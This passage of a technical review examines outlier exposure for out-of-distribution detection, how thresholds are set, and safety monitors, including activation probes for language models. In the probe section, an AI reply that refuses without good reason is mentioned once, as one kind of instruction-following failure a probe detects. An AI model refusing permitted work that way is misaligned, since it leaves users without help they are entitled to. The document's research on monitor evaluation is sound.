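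The published algorithm doesn't quite match this explanation. It rescales every mixture to length one before computing the losses, which removes most of the difference in length that the argument depends on. It also draws the shell for each mixture at random, so the auxiliary part has no pattern to learn between mixtures and shells. The method may still work, but possibly for reasons other than the geometry above.

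The next table gives near-OOD results for CIFAR-10 classifiers, tested on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. VOS and NPOS also synthesise outliers from features. VOS draws them from the tails of a bell curve fitted to each class, and NPOS creates them near the most isolated training examples.

| Method | Training outliers | AUROC | FPR95 | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | None | 87.7% | 53.5% | 95.2% |
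| VOS | Synthesised | 86.7% | 67.3% | 95.0% |
| NPOS | Synthesised | 87.3% | 45.0% | – |
| BootOOD | Synthesised | 92.4% | 31.3% | 95.1% |
| MixOE | External | 88.6% | 56.1% | 94.6% |
| Outlier exposure | External | 94.1% | 19.7% | 94.2% |

BootOOD beats MixOE and comes within two points of outlier exposure in AUROC, though it accepts many more OOD images at the usual threshold. Its classification accuracy is also slightly higher. VOS and NPOS have a lower AUROC than a plain classifier, so synthesising outliers is not a safe default.

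Wang, Qin and colleagues also claim that BootOOD, with an AUROC of 83.1%, beats every method that uses external outliers on CIFAR-100. This is hard to reconcile with the 88.3% that Zhang and colleagues reported for outlier exposure on the near-OOD sets of the same benchmark, although their training outliers resembled one of the test sets. BootOOD can only have come out ahead if outlier exposure did much worse in the newer comparison.

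Another doubt is that BootOOD's results use a different test-time score for each dataset: the length of the feature vector on CIFAR-10, entropy on CIFAR-100 and maximum class probability on ImageNet-200.

| Score after BootOOD training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature length | 92.4% | 43.1% | 74.8% |
| Entropy | 88.3% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| Maximum class probability | 89.2% | 82.3% | 84.2% |
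| Energy | 87.7% | 82.0% | 80.8% |

Wang, Qin and colleagues say they chose each score using only in-distribution validation data, but they don't explain how they could tell from such data which score detects unfamiliar images best. The scores they chose are the ones with the highest test AUROC. If they had used maximum class probability throughout, BootOOD's CIFAR-10 result would have been 89.2%, below the 90.7% of a nearest-neighbour score that needs no special training.

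Feature length does worse than chance on CIFAR-100, although the method is designed to give unfamiliar images shorter features. The paper also describes familiar and unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images as well separated by length. Either one of these results must be wrong or the score must measure length differently.

### The choices that remain

Pseudo-outliers made by mixing two classes are still an outlier set, and they cover some unfamiliar inputs better than others. On ImageNet-200, BootOOD scored slightly higher than maximum class probability on near-OOD images (84.2% against 83.3%) but slightly lower on far-OOD images (89.3% against 90.1%). Wang, Qin and colleagues also tried making pseudo-outliers by shuffling features, which helped more on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. A developer choosing how to make pseudo-outliers therefore still has to guess which kinds of unfamiliar input the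 model will receive.

Training on mixtures may also lead the network to treat ambiguous images of familiar things as unfamiliar, because a half-cat, half-dog mixture lies where one would expect a real photograph that could be either animal. This is useful for catching errors but not for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Other settings also have large effects. The table gives the lowest and highest results from changing one setting at a time, with the outlier swap for comparison. The Posterior Network rows give AUPR for precision, with SVHN as the test set, and the other rows give AUROC.

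| What changed | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier set, mutual information, CIFAR-10 | 78.5% | 92.6% |
| Density model, Posterior Network, CIFAR-10 | 56.0% | 72.8% |
| Encoder, Posterior Network, CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 77.7% |
| Feature layers, Mahalanobis distance, CIFAR-10 | 60.5% | 86.7% |
| Final score, BootOOD, CIFAR-100 | 43.1% | 83.1% |

The density-model row compares a mixture of six bell curves with the default flow. It leaves out a mixture of two, with which the classifier failed to train. Maximum class probability hardly changed, at 73.5% with the mixture and 72.8% with the flow, so only precision suffered. No density model was best on every dataset either. A shorter version of the default flow was best on Sensorless Drive, by more than nine points, but was the worst of the flows on another tabular dataset.

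The encoder row is less certain because Charpentier and colleagues report both 57.7% and 72.8% for a simple convolutional encoder without explaining the difference. Charpentier's thesis, *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data* (2024), treats training, architecture and the prior as separate design choices for related methods. For Mahalanobis distance, the higher value comes from using only the last feature layer, and the lower one from combining several.

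These ranges come from different tests, and some include options that a competent developer would quickly reject, so they don't prove that training without outliers is just as fragile. BootOOD's numerical settings mattered little on CIFAR-100, where changing the number of shells or the weight of the outlier loss lowered AUROC by at most 1.3%. A developer who trains on outliers also has to choose an architecture and a score, so leaving the outliers out removes one source of variation, even if a density model or a synthesis rule adds another.

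Scores computed from an already trained classifier need neither real nor synthetic outliers, but the best one still depends on the test data. *GAFD-CC* (Zou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve such scores on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. ReAct, which caps large activations, had an AUROC of 94.4% on scenes from the SUN collection and 90.5% on textures. ViM, which combines features and logits, had 81.1% on the scenes, the lowest of the twelve, and 96.8% on the textures. The paper's own score compares an image's features with the average features for the predicted class and adjusts the result by the energy score. It had the highest average AUROC, 89.9%, but scored lower than ReAct on the scenes.

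In-distribution data offer limited help with these choices. Classification accuracy is a poor guide, since Posterior Network classified CIFAR-10 best with a ResNet encoder (87.9% against 84.9% for VGG-16) but detected SVHN better with VGG-16 (77.7% against 72.3%). If a developer tunes on a few outlier images instead, detection depends on outliers again, through the validation set. This dependence is probably weaker, because the developer uses the images only to choose among a handful of settings, not to train the network's weights. Tuning on outliers can still mislead, as it would have with SVHN in Corbière and colleagues' perturbation test.

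## What can be claimed for a safety monitor trained on outliers?

A safety monitor watches a deployed model's inputs or outputs and raises an alarm or hands over control. A developer who builds one from an uncertainty score can claim that it detects the kinds of unfamiliar input used to test it, at a stated rate of false alarms. Any wider claim assumes that what the network learned from its training outliers carries over to the hazards it meets in deployment, so choosing those outliers also means making an assumption about the hazards.

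### From a score to an alarm

To turn a score into a monitor, the developer computes it for familiar inputs that were not used in training and sets a threshold that, say, 5% of them score above. In operation, an input that scores above the threshold raises an alarm and triggers a fallback, such as having a person review the image, slowing the vehicle, or withholding the system's answer.

This procedure fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5% whichever outliers the network trained on, but the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor catches can still vary. In an invented example, a system receives one million inputs, of which 1,000 are unfamiliar. The monitor catches 80% of the unfamiliar inputs after training with outlier set A and 50% after training with set B.

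| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs caught | 800 | 500 |
| Unfamiliar inputs missed | 200 | 500 |
| False alarms | 49,950 | 49,950 |
| All alarms | 50,750 | 50,450 |
| Alarms per million inputs | 5.075% | 5.045% |

The swap raises the number of missed cases from 200 to 500, but the number of alarms falls by only 300, or 0.6%. Such a small drop would be hard to notice, because the number of false alarms varies by chance by about 218 (one standard deviation) from one batch of a million inputs to the next. The threshold is also an estimate. If the developer set it on 10,000 familiar inputs, the true false-alarm rate could easily be off by 0.2 percentage points, or about 2,000 alarms per million inputs.

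Other checks would reveal the loss. If people review every alarm, the number they confirm falls from 800 to 500, although this could also mean that fewer unfamiliar inputs arrived. Reviewing accepted inputs is slow, because even with set B only about one in 1,900 is a missed case. Planting inputs known to be unfamiliar in the stream is more efficient. A hundred of them are enough to distinguish 80% detection from 50%, but only for the kind of input planted.

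Detecting even 50% of unfamiliar inputs would be a good result for many ordinary classifiers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports an average FPR95 of 66.5% for maximum class probability, across fourteen image classifiers and three OOD test sets. At the threshold used above, a monitor with that average rate would miss 665 of the 1,000 unfamiliar inputs.

### Should examples of hazards help set the threshold?

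A developer who has outliers for training might also use them to choose the threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested whether this helps. They built 24 monitors to reject wrong predictions, using three image datasets, two networks and four scores, including maximum class probability and energy. They tested each monitor against nine threats, including new classes, blurred or brightened images, and images altered to mislead the classifier.

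Each threshold was set in four ways: on familiar images alone, with examples of the threat used in the test, with examples of the other eight threats, and with examples of all nine. Thresholds set with examples of only the tested threat were the best. Those set with all nine threats were not measurably better than those set with the other eight, because the other eight diluted the examples of the tested threat.

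When the threat was unknown, setting the threshold on familiar images alone was safer than setting it on the other eight threats. It did better on one balanced measure of missed errors and false alarms, and equally well on another. Dang and colleagues suggest that unrelated threats spread out the scores of both correct and wrong predictions, which results in a poorly placed threshold. A broad outlier set may therefore be a bad choice for setting a network's threshold, even though variety usually makes outliers more useful in training.

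Tuning a threshold to maximise the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, can also make a monitor reject every input. In 116 of their 864 initial experiments, Dang and colleagues got a threshold so low that this happened on the test data. They had tuned it on data with very unequal numbers of right and wrong predictions, and balancing the data reduced the problem.

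### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches, whether or not the inputs are unfamiliar. When they brightened CIFAR-10 test images, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at three increasing levels of brightness. If the images at the mildest level count as OOD, a perfect OOD detector rejects all of them, including the 80.4% that the classifier labels correctly.

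A perfect OOD detector accepts every familiar input, including those the classifier gets wrong. In the invented case, a classifier that mislabels 2% of familiar inputs makes 19,980 such errors, about twenty times the number of unfamiliar inputs. Good OOD results can therefore give what Guérin and colleagues call a false impression of safety.

The two criteria agree on inputs that belong to none of the known classes, because any label the classifier gives them is wrong. A developer may also have good reason to care more about these inputs than about ordinary mistakes. But the safety claim has to state whether the monitor is meant to catch these inputs or ordinary mistakes.

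*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines three measures for comparing such claims. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful service lost to false alarms. In the simplest version, each is a share of all inputs. If the classifier in the invented case labels every familiar input correctly, switching from set A to set B lowers the safety gain from 0.0008 to 0.0005, raises the residual hazard from 0.0002 to 0.0005, and leaves the availability cost at 0.04995.

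### Does outlier exposure ask the right question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* raises the more basic objection that a classifier's uncertainty does not measure whether an image comes from a different source than the training data. A classifier of cats and dogs learns features that separate cats from dogs, so its uncertainty about an aeroplane concerns which of those two labels to give. A classifier can be very uncertain about familiar photographs with several correct labels, yet show little uncertainty about some unfamiliar images, such as striped textures.

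According to the paper, outlier exposure doesn't remove this mismatch, because the network can still only choose among the known classes. This applies to maximum class probability, which can be low either because an image is ambiguous or because it resembles an outlier. It applies less to evidential classifiers, which can distinguish the two cases through their precision, α0. As derived earlier, the ideal precision depends on how probable an input is under the labelled data relative to the outlier set. This is close to what detectors should determine, according to the paper, but it still depends on the developer's choice of outliers.

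The paper's experiment compared two versions of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, one trained normally and one with outlier exposure using TIN-597, the OpenOOD benchmark's outlier set. Both versions trained for 100 epochs with three random seeds, and the outlier loss had a weight of 0.5. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the test sets with new classes, but not on MNIST. The paper interprets this as a sign of sensitivity to the choice of outliers, although the experiment varied the test data and not the training outliers.

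The experiment also measured accuracy on unusual images of known classes. These came from two other photograph collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, and from CIFAR-10 test images with fifteen kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by over 10% across these datasets. The paper doesn't specify whether this is in percentage points or relative terms, but either loss would matter to a developer who needs the classifier to recognise a truck in fog. More generally, the paper advises deciding first whether the system should handle a given change in its inputs or only detect it.

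Some of this loss may be specific to the outlier set. STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain photographs from ImageNet, as does the outlier set, TIN-597. A network that learned to be uncertain about ImageNet-style photographs would also do badly on trucks and ships from the same source. This would not explain a loss on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Training with a second outlier set would show how much of the loss depends on the choice of outliers.

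A developer could also leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate network on outliers as the monitor. This preserves the classifier's accuracy but requires extra computation, and the second network's uncertainty would be a less direct guide to the classifier's mistakes.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds to the paper and calls its own findings complementary. It identifies a benchmark whose supposedly OOD test set included a class from the training data. Correcting the test protocol raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%, so some apparent failures of OOD detectors are errors in the test. But the response doesn't dispute the broader argument, and it reports a similar gap between detectors built with knowledge of the OOD data and those built without it.

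### A field case: diseased apple leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tested outlier training on a more practical task. A ResNet-18 was trained on 8,527 photographs of apple leaves to classify each leaf as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The OOD test sets contained images of cars, textures and flowers, none of which were used to train any method. Four methods trained on 1,600 outlier images from ImageNet-O, a dataset of images chosen to mislead ImageNet classifiers.

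The table gives AUROCs for the three test sets. Accuracy is the average over the five leaf classes.

| Method | Saw outliers in training? | Accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | No | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate yes/no output per class | No | 94.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Energy score | No | 93.4% | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |
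| Outlier exposure | Yes | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy training | Yes | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| WOODS | Yes, mixed with unlabelled leaves | 91.6% | 77.7% | 87.4% | 76.2% |
| Extra class for outliers | Yes | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Outlier exposure did not reduce accuracy on familiar leaves. Shah did not measure accuracy on unusual photographs of known diseases, so this result doesn't contradict the drops in accuracy found with CIFAR-10.

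The extra class detected almost all the outliers, although the earlier experiment with keyboards and porcupines suggested that this method works only when test outliers resemble the training ones. Apple leaves are a much narrower category than the usual benchmark classes, and ImageNet-O is far more varied than cups and skyscrapers, so the network may have learned to recognise apple leaves and assign everything else to the extra class. Outlier exposure and energy training used the same images, also labelled as outliers, so the labels are a weak reason for Shah to treat the extra class as an upper bound and exclude it from the comparison.

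The choice of baseline also affects the conclusion. On flowers, outlier exposure had a higher AUROC than the classifier with separate yes/no outputs, but a worse FPR95 (84.7% against 74.5%). If familiar leaves are the positive class, as is usual in such work, the yes/no classifier, which was trained without outliers, would have missed fewer flowers at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar leaves. Energy training reduced FPR95 to 21.2%.

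The size of the gain over the ordinary baseline is uncertain. The results table lists an AUROC of 41.5% for maximum class probability on flowers, while the text lists 58%. The two figures add up to almost 100%, as they would if the score had the wrong sign in one of them. The study also has no repeated runs, and its single author had limited computing power.

More importantly for a safety claim, cars and textures are unlikely hazards in an orchard. The original dataset also contained rarer diseases and leaves with several diseases at once, which Shah removed to simplify the task. A held-out disease would have been a harder and more relevant test. Shah used only one outlier set, so we can't tell from this study how much the results depend on that choice.

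WOODS learns from an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, such as a deployed system might collect, so the developer has less need to guess the hazards in advance. In this test the mixture was artificial, with ImageNet-O supplying the unfamiliar half. The method was also hard to train, and one run lost 20% of its validation accuracy before Shah changed the settings.

### Monitors of language models

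Developers increasingly monitor language models with activation probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal signals as input. Probes are trained on labelled examples of what to flag and what to ignore, so they are not outlier detectors, but they also depend on the choice of training examples. Recent experiments measure this dependence more directly than most work on outlier sets does.

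In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each concept covers several kinds of conversation. For instance, a reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing without good reason, contradicting a document the user supplied, or embellishing a text.

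In one test, a probe was trained on a single kind of outlier and its AUROC was measured on the others. In another, one kind was removed from the training data to measure how much of the usual improvement on that kind remained. The table gives the results for Gemma-3-27B-IT, with both real conversations and ones written by language models.

| Concept | AUROC on other kinds, synthetic | AUROC on other kinds, real | Gain kept without the kind, synthetic | Gain kept without the kind, real |
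|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 98% | 87% | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 86% | 75% | 90% | 76% |
| Instruction followed | 80% | 59% | about 67% | 51% |

A developer monitoring for high-stakes situations could leave one kind of conversation out of the training examples and lose little performance. But for instruction following, a probe trained on one kind of real conversation did little better than chance on the others. How much the choice of training examples matters therefore depends on what the probe monitors, so developers can't rely on results for one concept to predict results for another.

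Adding more examples didn't make up for poor coverage. When the generating model received only a general description of instruction following, 590 examples gave an average AUROC of 71%, while a probe trained on the evaluation data reached 98%.

Checkervarty recommends listing the kinds of conversation a concept covers, generating examples of each, and measuring how well a probe trained on one kind detects the others. This requires no data from deployment, but it can only test the kinds the developer thought to list. The study is a preprint by one researcher, though its ordering of the three concepts also held on three smaller models.

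*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a related problem. Probes for detecting misuse of Google's language model failed under some changes that occur in real use, especially the shift from short to long inputs. To generalise broadly, the probes needed both a suitable design and varied training data.

Text classifiers trained without outliers can also fail completely as monitors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. On sentence pairs based on image captions, its four uncertainty scores had FPR95s between 95.0% and 95.7%, about the same as raising alarms at random. Nobody seems to have tested whether evidential training with different outlier sets would improve on this.

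### One layer among several

Outlier exposure is easiest to justify when other safeguards can catch what it misses. Suppose a second monitor in the invented example catches half of the unfamiliar inputs, independently of the first, and also flags 5% of familiar ones. The number of missed inputs then falls from 200 to 100 with outlier set A and from 500 to 250 with set B, but the number of false alarms rises to about 97,400.

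A second monitor may catch nothing new if it fails on the same inputs as the first, which is more likely when both were trained on the same outliers. It therefore makes sense to combine outlier exposure with a method that needs no outliers, or with a check on something other than the image.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests a combination of three monitors, none of them trained on outliers, on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for. The second compares four properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edge detail, with those of the training images. The third checks whether the network's internal signals resemble those of its correct detections.

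The table gives shares of all 2,212 test images. The last column is the share of errors that a monitor would catch if it rejected the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Errors caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
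| Internal signals | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, far more than any one of them alone, but they rejected 41% of all images to do it. Rejecting that many at random would have caught nearly as many errors. Only the monitor of internal signals did much better than chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too large for safety-critical use.

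The layers were more useful on corrupted images. With strong noise or blur, the monitor of image properties rejected every image, which is reasonable when most of the network's results are wrong. But with a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network failed on 38.6% of images, and this monitor caught less than a sixth of the failures. The monitor needs no outliers, but it still depends on which image properties someone chose to measure.

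The order of the layers also matters. A second monitor that checks only the inputs flagged by the first can remove false alarms with little extra computation, but it can't recover what the first one missed, so a poor choice of training examples for the first monitor limits the whole system. In the Gemini work, combining probes with prompted classifiers, which are language models instructed to judge a text, gave the best accuracy with little computation.

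### What a developer should document

Readers of a safety claim should be able to see how much it depends on the training outliers. For Corbière and colleagues' evidential CIFAR-10 classifier, the claim would list the three outlier sets tried and the result without outliers. It would also give the worst result, which was slightly below that baseline with SVHN, and the best, which was twelve points above it with CIFAR-100. Finally, it would identify TinyImageNet as the out-of-distribution data held out for testing.

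These entries support the claim that training on CIFAR-100 improved the detection of one collection of everyday photographs, but not the broader claim that the classifier detects unfamiliar images. The developer should list every outlier set tried, including those that did badly, because reporting only the best one hides the risk of a poor choice. The developer should also use the strongest available method without outliers as the baseline. In the apple-leaf study, replacing the ordinary baseline with a better one removed the apparent advantage of outlier exposure on flowers at the usual threshold, though not on cars or textures.

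In addition to AUROC, the developer of a deployed monitor should report the threshold, the data used to set it, the false-alarm rate, and the number of inputs caught and missed for each held-out hazard. If a monitor catches all 300 test examples of one hazard, the developer can claim only that its miss rate for that hazard is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This result is not evidence about other hazards, however many examples the test includes.

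The developer should choose test hazards, such as unknown diseases in an orchard, by analyzing how the system will be used, and not only from convenient public datasets. The developer should keep these hazards out of training, tuning and the choice of threshold. The record should also include the fallback for each alarm, the number of alarms the reviewers can handle, and accuracy on unusual inputs of known classes, which outlier exposure can reduce.

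The developer should test the monitor again after retraining it with different outliers. A new network design, outlier weight or image-resizing method also calls for a new test, because each can alter the scores. So can a new camera, a new known class or a change in the length of the texts a language model receives. During operation, the developer should retest when reviewers confirm fewer alarms than before, when the monitor misses more planted examples, or when an incident reveals a hazard that the original tests left out, even if the alarm rate is stable.
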